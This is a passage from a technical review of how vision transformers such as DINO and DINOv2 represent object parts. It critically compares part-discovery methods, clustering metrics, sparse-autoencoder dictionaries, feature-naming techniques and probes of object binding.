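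Both scores are 1 for perfect agreement, and papers usually print them as percentages. Take eight patches that annotators labelled as four wheel patches and four door patches:

| Groups | NMI | ARI | mIoU, one-to-one | mIoU, many-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 wheel; 4 door | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 tyre; 2 rim; 2 door glass; 2 door metal | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 wheel; 1 wheel with 4 door | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

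The second grouping makes no mistakes and is more detailed than the labels. But it scores worse on ARI and one-to-one matching than the third, which puts a wheel patch among the doors. NMI penalises the extra detail less, and many-to-one matching doesn't penalise it at all, so a method can improve its many-to-one score just by producing more groups.

Some datasets have no part outlines to compare the groups with. CUB, a collection of bird photographs, marks 15 points on each bird, and CelebA marks five on each face, near the eyes, nose and mouth. On CelebA, a group that covers part of the cheek and part of the background can still get a perfect score if it is correct at the five points.

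### How many groups, and of which vectors

Adding centres almost always lowers $J$, so researchers cannot find the number of parts by minimising it. For the first clustering, Amir and colleagues used the elbow method, which stops adding clusters when $J$ no longer falls much, but they set the number of parts by hand.

*Self-Supervised Learning of Object Parts for Semantic Segmentation* (Ziegler and Asano, 2022) shows the effect of this choice most clearly. Its method, Leopart, continues DINO's training with a task on patches. A teacher network assigns every patch of a large crop to one of 300 learned centres, spreading the patches evenly over the centres. The student learns to predict these assignments from other crops that overlap the first, including small ones. The class token's attention is used to restrict the loss mostly to foreground patches.

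Although Leopart is named for object parts, it was tested on Pascal VOC, using labels for whole objects only. The same network's mIoU was 38.2 with 100 clusters, 47.2 with 300 and 50.7 with 500. The researchers used the true labels to merge the clusters into classes, and they point out that doing this with one cluster per pixel would amount to full supervision.

In their results, a linear probe scored almost the same on the original DINO (50.6) as on SwAV (50.7), an older self-supervised method on a convolutional network. With 500 clusters, however, DINO scored only 17.4 and SwAV 35.7. The object classes were about equally readable from both, but accounted for less of the variation among DINO's patches. Poor clusters are therefore weak evidence that a network lacks information about parts.

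Leopart's extra training raised the clustering score by 33 points and the linear probe's score by 17. Removing the small crops from this training lowered the clustering score from 50.7 to 45.0, but the probe's score only from 67.8 to 66.1. So the training task seems to affect which differences between patch vectors are largest, even when it hardly changes what a linear probe can recover from them.

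To get from parts to objects without labels, Ziegler and Asano merged clusters that often appear next to each other. Their network of clusters grouped human hair with human faces. Bicycle wheels and car wheels formed separate clusters, whereas the clusters Amir and colleagues got from DINO often joined the same part across different kinds of object. Neither division is wrong, but the DINO clusters would better match a dataset that has one label for all wheels.

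Amir and colleagues found that DINO's early layers group patches mostly by their position in the image, and that position matters less in deeper layers. They therefore preferred late layers for finding parts. They chose middle layers for matching single points, because purely semantic vectors are similar for all the points on a tail, and some information about position helps to tell those points apart.

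Amir and colleagues clustered keys instead of tokens, queries or values because keys seemed slightly less sensitive to background clutter in DINO. Yu and colleagues later got better results with tokens for most networks. Amir and colleagues also observed that keys and queries carry more positional information than tokens and values in the middle layers, so the best choice of vector may depend on the layer.

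### Patches that straddle a boundary

Patches are square and don't follow the outlines of parts, so one patch can contain several parts. Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the groups in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*. Of 26,459 foreground patches from PartImageNet, 21.9% contained more than one part. For each part, they averaged the DINOv2 vectors of patches that lay almost entirely inside it. They then compared every patch with these averages and measured how evenly its similarity was spread over the parts (its entropy) and how much more similar it was to the closest part than to the second closest (its margin).

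Entropy rose and the margin shrank closer to a boundary. Their rank correlations with distance to the boundary were −0.38 and 0.36, so distance explains only a modest share of the differences in certainty. Rawlekar and colleagues conclude that the mixture of pixels in a boundary patch carries over into its vector. That is plausible, although a patch that is half wing and half body arguably should have an intermediate vector. Attention could also produce the effect by bringing information about the neighbouring part into patches that lie wholly inside one part. Comparing patches of this kind near a boundary with those far from one would help separate the two causes.

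The Part-DINO method divides the object into small regions along lines of strong contrast in the image, averages the DINOv2 vectors inside each region, and runs k-means on the averages. With 16 groups on CUB, this gave an NMI of 65.5% and an ARI of 46.0%, compared with 56.9% and 35.1% for clustering patches directly. Drawing the regions along edges in DINOv2's vectors instead gave an NMI of 56.4% and an ARI of 39.0%. DINOv2's vectors thus seem more useful for identifying which part a region belongs to than for drawing the region's outline.

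On a version of PartImageNet with 50 groups, ARI rose from 60.0% to 65.4%, but NMI fell from 40.4% to 30.1%. Rawlekar and colleagues call this drop slight and attribute it to NMI's tolerance for small, pure groups. A ten-point drop is more than slight, and NMI should fall if the regions lump different parts together.

Part-DINO requires no additional training, but it depends on human labels. Its foreground masks come from SAM 3, a successor to SAM, which was trained on masks. On datasets with several kinds of object, it also builds a separate set of part centres for each category, which requires knowing the category of each reference image. It therefore uses 50 groups per category, while some competing methods share 50 groups across all categories.

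On CelebA, clustering patches directly gave an NMI of at most 3.3%, close to what random groups would get. Part-DINO reached 41% to 45% on the same dataset by averaging DINOv2's vectors over regions. The vectors therefore contain information about eyes, noses and mouths, but direct clustering failed to recover it.

### Assumptions about shape

Most newer methods add an assumption about what parts look like and train new components to satisfy it. Earlier ones assumed that a part is a single compact blob, and penalised patches far from the part's centre. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*, replaced this with a penalty on total variation, which is the amount of change between neighbouring patches:

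$$L_{\text{tv}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k}\sum_{i,j} \lvert \nabla a^k_{ij} \rvert$$

Here $a^k_{ij}$ is the degree to which the patch at row $i$ and column $j$ belongs to part $k$, on a grid of $H \times W$ patches. The difference is visible in a single row of eight patches across a car, four of which belong to the part:

| Patches in the part | Variance of their positions | Changes between neighbours |
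|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (one block) | 1.25 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 (two wheels) | 4.25 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 (scattered) | 5.00 | 7 |

A penalty on distance from the centre is almost as high for the two wheels as for scattered patches. The total variation of the wheels is closer to that of the single block, so using it as the penalty allows a part to have several pieces as long as each is connected.

PDiscoFormer learns one vector per part and assigns each patch to the nearest one. It is trained to predict the image's class, so it needs class labels but no part labels. Aniraj and colleagues compared it with PDiscoNet, an earlier method that assumes compact parts, on the same kind of transformer. On birds, whose parts are mostly compact, NMI with eight parts rose from 65.0% to 69.9%. On flowers, where petals and leaves spread over the picture, the overlap between the discovered parts and the true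 flower region rose from 2.0% to 73.3% with four parts. They also changed other components, so total variation may not account for the whole difference.

*Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) compares shape penalties on the same frozen DINOv2 network. Replacing the penalties in its method, MPAE, with the older compactness penalty lowered NMI from 55.1% to 17.3% and ARI from 73.5% to 18.7%. A score for discovered parts can therefore depend more on the assumption about shape than on the network's vectors.

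### Reading a network and training new components

MPAE keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains a small transformer, a linear layer and a decoder around it. The transformer produces one descriptor per part for each image. The linear layer is applied to DINOv2's vectors to measure how similar each patch is to each descriptor. The method hides 90% of the patches, fills each gap with the descriptors that match it best, and trains the decoder to restore the missing pixels. Patches that look alike and have similar vectors therefore end up with the same descriptor.

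The table gives the scores Rawlekar and colleagues collected for 16 groups on CUB and 50 on PartImageNet. All the methods use DINOv2 except the original clustering, which uses DINO.

| Method | Trained components | CUB NMI | CUB ARI | PartImageNet NMI | PartImageNet ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clustering | None | 50.6 | 26.1 | 37.8 | 16.5 |
| Clustering with SAM 3 masks | None | 56.9 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
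| Part-DINO | None | 65.5 | 46.0 | 30.1 | 65.4 |
| PDiscoFormer, frozen network | Part vectors and a classifier | 69.5 | 50.0 | 44.5 | 57.9 |
| MPAE | Descriptors, linear layer and decoder | 79.0 | 66.6 | 53.7 | 74.2 |

Between the first two rows, ARI on PartImageNet rises by 43 points while NMI rises by less than three. The second row uses both a newer network and better foreground masks, so the table can't show how much each contributed.

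Only the methods that train nothing show directly how the frozen vectors were already organised, and even they add information when their masks or boundaries come from elsewhere. MPAE's results are closer to a probe's. They show that a trained readout can separate parts using information in the vectors, but the training may have created the division. MPAE also depends indirectly on labels, because it scores the restored pixels partly with VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet's labels. Without VGG-19, its NMI falls from 55.1% to 19.7%.

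This affects the earlier comparison, in which MPAE did better on DINOv2 than on CLIP or SAM. The ranking shows which network suits MPAE best, but it is weaker evidence about which network separates parts best by itself, particularly if the researchers chose MPAE's settings using DINOv2.

Another problem with the scores is that NMI can rise when a method divides objects into fewer regions. One of MPAE's losses pushes different parts of an object apart. When the researchers removed it, the average number of regions per object fell from 9.3 to 3.9, and some objects were no longer divided. Yet NMI rose slightly, from 55.1% to 56.4%. With eight groups instead of 50, it rose from 33.5% to 55.7%.

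The likely reason is that PartImageNet's labels combine the part with the kind of object, as in "bird head" or "car tyre". If there were 11 kinds of object with four parts each, all equally common, a method that sorted patches perfectly by kind of object but never divided an object into parts would have an NMI of 0.78. Its ARI would be only about 0.38, but MPAE's ARI also rose without the loss. High scores on such a dataset may therefore come largely from recognising the kind of object rather than its parts.

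Sensible parts can also lower the score. MPAE requires every part to appear at least once in each small batch of images. With batches of 32 faces instead of eight, it picked out sunglasses and hands as parts, and NMI on CelebA fell from 59.6% to 25.5%. Sunglasses recur across photographs of faces, but no annotator had marked them.

### Registers trained to collect parts

*RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) departs furthest from reading an existing network, because it trains a new one. Registers are extra tokens that correspond to no patch. In RATS, patches no longer attend to one another directly. Each layer gathers information from the patches into a limited number of registers, mixes it among registers within the same attention head, and then sends it back to the patches. The network is trained with DINO's loss, unchanged. To find regions, the method assigns each patch to the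 register whose vector it most resembles.

The paper claims an average gain of 12 mIoU points on five benchmarks over AdaSlot, an earlier method in which a set of vectors competes to represent regions. That gain is for 192 registers against AdaSlot's 33 vectors, measured with many-to-one matching, which favours the method with more groups. With 33 registers the gain is 9.8 points. The advantage almost disappears when measured by ARI, with RATS scoring 19.6% with 192 registers and AdaSlot 19.3%.

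PartImageNet is the only one of the five benchmarks with human part labels. On it, RATS with 33 registers scores 46.9 and AdaSlot 30.7, a larger gap than the average. The paper also compares a small RATS with a standard transformer trained by DINO, using six regions from each. Averaged over the five benchmarks, RATS raises one-to-one mIoU from 19.3 to 23.1 and ARI from 8.7% to 19.2%. This is better evidence that the registers help, because both networks have the same number of groups. It shows that changing the architecture can make DINO's training produce clearer regions, but it is little evidence of how an ordinary DINO network arranges its patches.

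To test whether the regions recur across images, the researchers learned a dictionary of 4,096 typical register vectors and named each entry after the part its registers most often attended to. Some entries located similar parts on different kinds of object, such as a car-tyre entry that also located bicycle wheels. On average, though, only 32% of the registers assigned to an entry attended to the part it was named after, compared with 15% for a random baseline.

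## Finding and naming features with learned dictionaries and reverse probes

A sparse dictionary describes each patch token as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It can therefore record that a patch is on a car's wheel, in shadow and near the bottom of the photograph, whereas k-means cannot record all three because it puts each patch in exactly one group. Researchers train dictionaries without labels, so a dictionary may pick up regularities that nobody thought to annotate, but someone then has to work out what each direction stands for.

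### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Researchers usually learn a sparse dictionary by training a small network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on stored tokens from the frozen network. Let $h$ be a token of $D$ numbers and let the dictionary have $M$ directions $d_1, \dots, d_M$, where $M$ is usually larger than $D$.

1. The encoder computes a score for every direction, $a = W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}$.
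2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero and leaves the activations $z$. A "vanilla" SAE zeroes the negative scores and penalises the sum of the rest. A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ largest, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each direction.
3. The decoder rebuilds the token from the directions that are still active, $\hat h = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce the loss

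$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second is the vanilla SAE's penalty, which a TopK SAE doesn't need. Each direction and its activation form one feature. K-means is the special case in which one activation is 1 and the rest are 0.

The sparsity rule affects which features the SAE learns. Suppose a token is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the token exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Using the third direction alone is sparser, and its activation of 5 is less than the total of 7 for the other two. If the first direction stood for wheels and the second for shadow, the sparsity rule would therefore favor learning a separate feature for wheels in shadow, provided that shadowed wheels are common enough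 in the training photographs.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list this merging among the known failures of SAEs. An SAE can also split one concept across several features, or learn a general feature that misses some cases, which more specialised features cover instead.

### Why repeated training gives different dictionaries

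Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs on DINOv2 four times with the same data and changed only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries, they paired each direction $d_j$ with a direction $d'_{\pi(j)}$ from the other run, choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average similarity:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} d_j \cdot d'_{\pi(j)}$$

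All directions have length one, so identical dictionaries score 1 even if their directions are in a different order. TopK SAEs scored 0.542. As a first approximation, the researchers take such a score to mean that half of the features reappear in a new run and unrelated ones replace the other half. Turning every direction by about 57 degrees would give the same average. In one of their examples, the second most important feature for "rabbit" had a similarity of only 0.58 to its match in another run.

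The directions of an ordinary SAE can point anywhere, and many different sets of directions rebuild the tokens about equally well. The archetypal SAE restricts the choice by making every direction a weighted average of real data:

$$d_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, c_i, \qquad w_{ji} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_{ji} = 1$$

Ideally the $c_i$ would be all the training tokens, but there are more than 250 million, so the method uses 32,000 k-means centres. A relaxed version also allows each direction a small free correction.

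| Dictionary for DINOv2 | Variance explained | Stability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.973 |

The constraint greatly improves stability and barely worsens reconstruction. Part of the improvement may come from the starting point, since each direction in the paper's pseudocode starts as one of the k-means centres. If the four runs shared one set of centres, they also started from the same dictionary, which would raise the stability score by itself.

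A stable dictionary can still make the same mistakes every time. To test for this, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a feature that was active exactly when the object was present. On DINOv2's vectors, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94.5% of the time and the TopK SAE 81.4%. If all objects are equally common, a feature that is never active would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of objects in the set, so the TopK SAE's result is weaker than it looks. The archetypal SAE recovered much more. The test gave each SAE exactly as many features as there were objects, but nobody knows the right number for ordinary photographs.

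### A dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an archetypal SAE to learn 32,000 features from DINOv2-Base, with about eight active per token. The dictionary explains just over 88% of the variance in the tokens of 1.4 million ImageNet images. It does not capture anything encoded only in the remaining variance.

They then looked at which features linear probes draw on. Replacing the token with its reconstruction splits a probe's output into one contribution per feature, apart from a constant:

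$$w \cdot h \;\approx\; \sum_j z_j\,(w \cdot d_j)$$

The importance of feature $j$ is its average activation multiplied by $w \cdot d_j$. A feature is therefore important if it is often strongly active and the probe gives its direction a large weight. This measures which features the probe uses, which may differ from those DINOv2 itself uses.

Classification drew on the widest range of features, including objects and parts of objects. The researchers say this is probably because the classifier has more outputs. For several animals, the three most important features included one that was active almost everywhere except on the animal. When the researchers masked the animal, this feature disappeared from the background. They call such features "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a learned negation, meaning "the object exists, but not here". A simpler explanation is that attention spreads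 information about the animal to the background patches. The masking test doesn't distinguish between the two. In either case, someone who looked only at where the feature is active might name it "grass".

For segmentation, the 50 most important features all activated along outlines, such as the edges of animal ears and towers. For depth, the researchers altered images to remove cues, for example by blurring away shadows, and grouped the features by how their activations changed. The three main groups responded to perspective lines, shadows, and sudden changes in texture. Some depth features responded to a mixture of cues.

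Not every feature describes the content of a patch. Three were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Hundreds were active only on DINOv2's registers, and the ones the researchers inspected responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting and motion blur.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel and colleagues) has the clearest examples of parts, with separate features for the ears, faces and paws of rabbits. Other features marked the edges of petals, the shadows of dogs, and barbers but not their clients. A dictionary can therefore separate parts that were never labelled. But the researchers picked these examples from 16,000 features, so the examples don't show how many of the other features represent parts, or whether the ear feature covers most rabbit ears.

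### Whether features are independent directions

Sparse autoencoders are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a token's representation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, and that these directions are nearly orthogonal. If they are, changing one feature has little effect on the readout of the others.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues use this hypothesis as a working baseline but report several results that do not fit it. The directions in their dictionary were more similar than random directions would be, especially among the 100 most important features for a single task. Some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as white shirts and black shirts, or vertical and horizontal lines. Each pair looks like two ends of one scale, although the SAE has a separate feature for each end.

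Some of the similarity may come from the SAE. Coherence measures how similar a dictionary's directions are to each other. In the table above, the archetypal constraint raises it from 0.728 to 0.973 for the same network. A dictionary trained under that constraint is therefore weak evidence about how similar DINOv2's own features are.

The paper proposes an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It treats a token as a sum of several weighted averages, each taken over its own set of landmarks:

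$$h = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is landmark $j$ in set $i$, and $S$ is the small group of sets in use. A token might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. On this view, a concept is a bounded region around a landmark, and moving far enough in the rabbit direction gives vectors unlike any that the network produces for real images.

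An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and a layer adds up the outputs of its heads. This is the theoretical argument for the hypothesis, but the value vectors come from the image being processed, so it doesn't show that different images share the same landmarks. The experiments have a similar weakness. The researchers rebuilt tokens more accurately with only ten landmarks per image than with the SAE, but they fitted those landmarks to each image separately, and many patches within an image look alike. The SAE uses one dictionary for all images. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

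A successful linear probe cannot show whether the hypothesis is right, because a flat boundary can separate two convex regions that do not overlap. If it is right, features are also harder to name. Fel and colleagues prove that different sets of landmarks can produce the same collection of tokens, so one layer's tokens would not be enough to identify the landmarks.

### Naming features by overlap

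Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) is an early method for naming individual units in an image network. It compares the region where a unit is active with regions that annotators have labelled, and names the unit after the concept with the best overlap, measured as intersection divided by union. Suppose a unit is active on ten patches. The label "wheel" covers nine patches, eight of them among the ten, so it scores 8/11, or 0.73. The label "round object" covers 14 patches, including all ten, so it scores 10/14, or 0.71. The unit is named "wheel", but it would have been named "round object" if the annotators had not labelled wheels.

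Researchers also commonly look at the patches on which a feature is most active. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) does this for dictionaries trained on DINOv2 and adds descriptions written by Gemma 3, a model that can caption images. It also checks the features in other ways, because the top patches can be misleading. If a feature is active on 5,000 patches and the strongest 50 all show wheels, the other 4,950 may show something else. In RATS, the names of the dictionary entries likewise fitted only a minority of the registers assigned to them.

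Klotz and colleagues score features on all the images in which they are active. They compare SAE features with the bird attributes that annotators marked in CUB, such as a striped belly. Matching each attribute to a single feature is unfair when the SAE has split the attribute across several features. Suppose ten images show the attribute, one feature is active on six of them and another on the remaining four, and neither is active anywhere else. F1, which penalizes both missed images and false alarms, is 0.75 for the first feature and 0.57 for the second. If either feature counts as detecting the attribute, the combined score is 1. Klotz and colleagues search for such groups by repeatedly adding the feature that best covers the images the group still misses.

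This procedure joins features with "or", so it handles an attribute that the SAE has split into several versions, but not one that requires two features at once. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a striped belly, which is split into a feature for stripes and a feature for the belly. Joined with "or", these would also respond to striped wings and plain bellies.

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were trained on whole-image vectors, and the main results are for CLIP. Groups of up to three features matched the attributes better than single features did, but all the SAEs performed well below a linear probe. A poor match in the dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the vectors lack the information.

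Features can also match attributes by chance. An untrained SAE matched attributes better as its dictionary grew, because there were more features to choose from, so the researchers subtracted its score. They also edited photographs to change one attribute, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. With TopK SAEs on the bird images, larger dictionaries kept matching the attributes better up to 2,048 features, but their features responded much less reliably to the edits. A feature's correlation with an attribute can therefore give good support for its name even if the feature doesn't respond correctly when that attribute changes.

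### Predicting clusters from labels

An ordinary probe predicts one label at a time from a vector. In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) instead predict the vector's cluster from all the labels at once.

They first run k-means on the vectors of whole photographs, which replaces each vector with a cluster number $C$. Each photograph also has a list $Y$ of labels for objects, scenes, materials, textures and other properties. A linear classifier $q$ then learns to predict $C$ from $Y$, and the researchers measure its loss on photographs it was not trained on. This gives an estimate of the mutual information between clusters and labels:

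$$I(C;Y) = H(C) - H(C \mid Y) \;\ge\; H(C) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 q(C \mid Y)\bigr]$$

This is the lower bound that Pimentel and colleagues used for ordinary probes, but with the roles of labels and vectors swapped, so $H(C)$ is now the uncertainty about the cluster.

Suppose four equally common clusters contain French horns alone, French horns with a player, guitars alone, and guitars with a player. Without labels, the uncertainty is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

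| Labels available | Uncertainty left | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Person | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Instrument and person | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The two labels identify each of the four clusters only in combination. If the classifier gave the correct cluster a probability of 0.9 each time, its loss would be 0.15 bits and the estimate would be 1.85 bits. Laina and colleagues found a real example in MoCo v2, an earlier version of MoCo v3. Two of its clusters fitted the ImageNet label "French horn", and the classifier told them apart much better when it also had labels such as "person".

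An ordinary probe could be trained to detect "French horn with a person", but someone would have to think of the combination first, and most combinations are too rare to train on. The reverse probe handles combinations more easily because each cluster has its own set of weights for all the labels. Like an ordinary linear probe, it still can't detect some combinations. Suppose one cluster contained horns with players and guitars alone, and another contained horns alone and guitars with players. The instrument and player labels together would fully determine the cluster, but the linear estimate would be zero bits.

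Laina and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet with 1,000 clusters. The table shows the normalised mutual information for some of the ResNet-50 networks, next to the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe.

| Training method | Linear accuracy, % | Reverse probe, NMI, % |
|---|---|---|
| OBoW | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 74.3 | 70.9 |
| BYOL | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| SeLa-v2 | 71.8 | 70.0 |
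| SwAV | 75.3 | 68.8 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| SimCLR | 69.7 | 65.6 |
| Supervised | – | 83.2 |

The two measures broadly agree, but DINO and SwAV have the highest linear accuracy among these self-supervised networks and only middling reverse-probe scores. Methods that use clustering during training, such as OBoW, DeepCluster-v2 and SeLa-v2, tended to score higher on the reverse probe than others with similar linear accuracy. With longer training, DeepCluster-v2's linear accuracy rose to 75.2% while its NMI fell to 69.4%. On vision transformers, the order of DINO and MoCo v3 reverses, with 81.5% for DINO, 79.1% for MoCo v3 and 94.4% for DeiT. The two self-supervised transformers trained for different lengths of time, so comparing them is not a fair test of the methods.

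This ranking depends heavily on the labels, although Laina and colleagues call it a ranking by interpretability. For MoCo v3, ImageNet's class labels alone give an NMI of 67.7%. Adding other object labels raises it by 1.5 points, and adding textures instead lowers it by 0.4. Extra labels cannot reduce the true information, so the drop must be an error in the estimate, and differences of that size between networks mean little. A network that grouped photographs by a property the labels don't cover would score badly even if its groups were sensible.

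Because the clusters contain whole photographs, the ranking is not direct evidence about parts, but the same method could be useful for patch tokens. A researcher could predict each patch's cluster from "car" and the patch's position, then add the label "wheel" and see whether the prediction improves. If it didn't, there would be little reason to name any of the clusters after wheels.

### Testing people on unnamed clusters

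People can recognise a group without having a word for it. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) showed participants a random selection of images from one cluster, followed by two new images. Participants had to pick the one new image that came from the same cluster, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

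The other image came either from anywhere outside the cluster or from the most similar cluster. The researchers tested clusters from SeLa, which learns its clusters during training, and from the first version of the contrastive method MoCo. They sorted the clusters by purity, the share of images with the cluster's most common ImageNet label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Purity | SeLa, random image | SeLa, similar cluster | MoCo, random image | MoCo, similar cluster |
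|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | 71.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| 40–50% | 94.2 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 63.2 |
| 60–70% | 99.7 | 63.2 | 98.8 | 64.7 |
| 90–100% | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

In clusters with a purity of 40–50%, no single ImageNet label covers most of the images, yet participants chose the right image over a random alternative about 94% of the time. A cluster that matches the labels poorly may therefore still be meaningful.

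However, participants could easily reject the random alternative by noticing that a cluster contains outdoor scenes, even if the network groups its images by something more specific. When the alternative came from a similar cluster, they were right only 55% to 75% of the time. The boundaries between similar clusters may be arbitrary, or they may follow differences that people cannot learn from a few examples. Laina and colleagues did not give ImageNet's own classes this harder test, so it is unclear how well people would do on categories known to be meaningful.

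When a reverse probe cannot predict a cluster, the label list may lack the right word, the cluster may depend on a combination of labels that a linear classifier cannot express, or k-means may have cut a continuous range at an arbitrary point. The human test can help separate these cases. If people can tell the cluster from its neighbours, one of the first two explanations is more likely. If they can't, an arbitrary cut becomes more plausible, although the network may still distinguish something that people don't see.

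### Automatic scores for feature names

Testing people on 32,000 features would be very expensive, so *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead. A captioning model first describes each cell of a 4 × 4 grid over every image. The language model receives the captions from five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the feature's activations, and proposes what the feature stands for. It then uses this explanation to predict the activations in ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

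Random images make the test harder to pass with a name that fits only the top examples. The researchers applied it to SAEs trained on patch vectors from three networks, including DINOv2. These are the results for DINOv2 on 100 ImageNet classes:

| SAE | Share of features active at once | Variance explained | Average explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 93% | 0.28 |
| TopK | 20% | 92% | 0.08 |
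| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 98% | 0.43 |

The vanilla and TopK SAEs reconstruct the tokens about equally well but have very different explanation scores, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that features are easy to explain. The matching-pursuit SAE, which adds features one at a time until the reconstruction is good, did best on both measures here, perhaps partly because it used far fewer features at once.

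Across all the networks and datasets, the explanation score did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of an SAE's quality. It also did not agree with the monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity of the images that activate a feature. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure that doesn't use human labels is enough to verify that features are interpretable. In tests by Klotz and colleagues, the monosemanticity score barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, which is another reason to distrust it.

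The captions can also cause a low explanation score. Each grid cell covers 16 of DINOv2's patches, so the caption for a feature that represents a rabbit's ear may also describe the head and the grass behind it. The captioning model is also instructed to describe only textures, shapes and colours, which makes it less likely to write "ear".

There is still little evidence that the score reflects human judgement. The comparison involved sixteen people and only two features, one for branches and one for water. On 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

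## What a part's vector says about the rest of the object

Attention lets a token take in information from all the other patches at every layer, so it is doubtful that the token of a beak patch mainly describes the beak. Yet people usually name a cluster or a dictionary feature after the place in the image where it is active, which assumes that a token mainly describes its own patch.

To test whether a part's vector carries information about the rest of the object, researchers have trained probes on pairs of tokens to predict whether their patches belong to the same object. They have also tried to predict the attributes of one part, such as the colour of a bird's bill, from the vector of another part.

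### Probing pairs of patches

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues trained probes to predict whether two patches belong to the same object. They used photographs from ADE20K, each of which DINOv2 divides into 1,369 patches. In each pass over the data, they sampled 64 patches per photograph and trained on the pairs among them. Most pairs come from different objects, so always predicting "different" is correct 72.6% of the time.

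If $x$ and $y$ are the two tokens, the two main probes are

$$p_{\text{linear}} = \sigma(w\cdot x + w\cdot y + b), \qquad p_{\text{quadratic}} = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $w$ has one weight for each of the token's $D$ numbers, and $W$ is a $D \times D$ matrix of weights. The researchers made $W$ symmetric so that the order of the patches doesn't matter. A "diagonal" version of the quadratic probe multiplies each number in $x$ only by the number in the same position in $y$, so it needs just $D$ weights.

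The full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onwards. The table shows its results for four Large-size networks. The third column gives the share of the 27.4% baseline errors that the probe removed, and the last column gives the best layer's position on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Best accuracy | Baseline errors removed | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
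| Trained with labels | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

MAE's 76.3% is lower than the 77.16% that Li and colleagues got by classifying two patches as "same" whenever the distance between them was below a single trained threshold. They call this a distance between patch embeddings but also say that it captures dataset statistics, so it is unclear whether they measured it between the vectors or in the image. Either way, MAE's tokens add little or nothing that a quadratic probe can use.

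The paper's baselines don't include an untrained network, but the low score for MAE also works as a control. The probe is a symmetric table, which has about 525,000 free weights for tokens of 1,024 numbers. If a probe of that size could reach 90% on any transformer's tokens, it should have done so on MAE's.

DINOv2's lead over the other networks may be exaggerated. To give every network the same patch grid, the researchers enlarged each photograph for CLIP and cut it into several crops of 224 × 224 pixels, while DINOv2 processed the whole photograph at once. When the two patches of a pair fell in different crops, CLIP's attention could not pass information between them. If the researchers treated MAE and the supervised network the same way, those networks had the same handicap.

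Li and colleagues also report that the quadratic probe beats plain similarity between the two tokens. The printed formula for this baseline has a minus sign that makes patches with similar tokens less likely to count as the same object. The sign may be a misprint, but if the experiment used it, the baseline was far too weak.

### Why the additive probe has to fail

The linear probe did much worse than the quadratic ones, and the paper takes this as a sign that the network represents the relation in quadratic form. But the linear probe would fail on any network. Its score is a sum of two separate terms, one for each patch:

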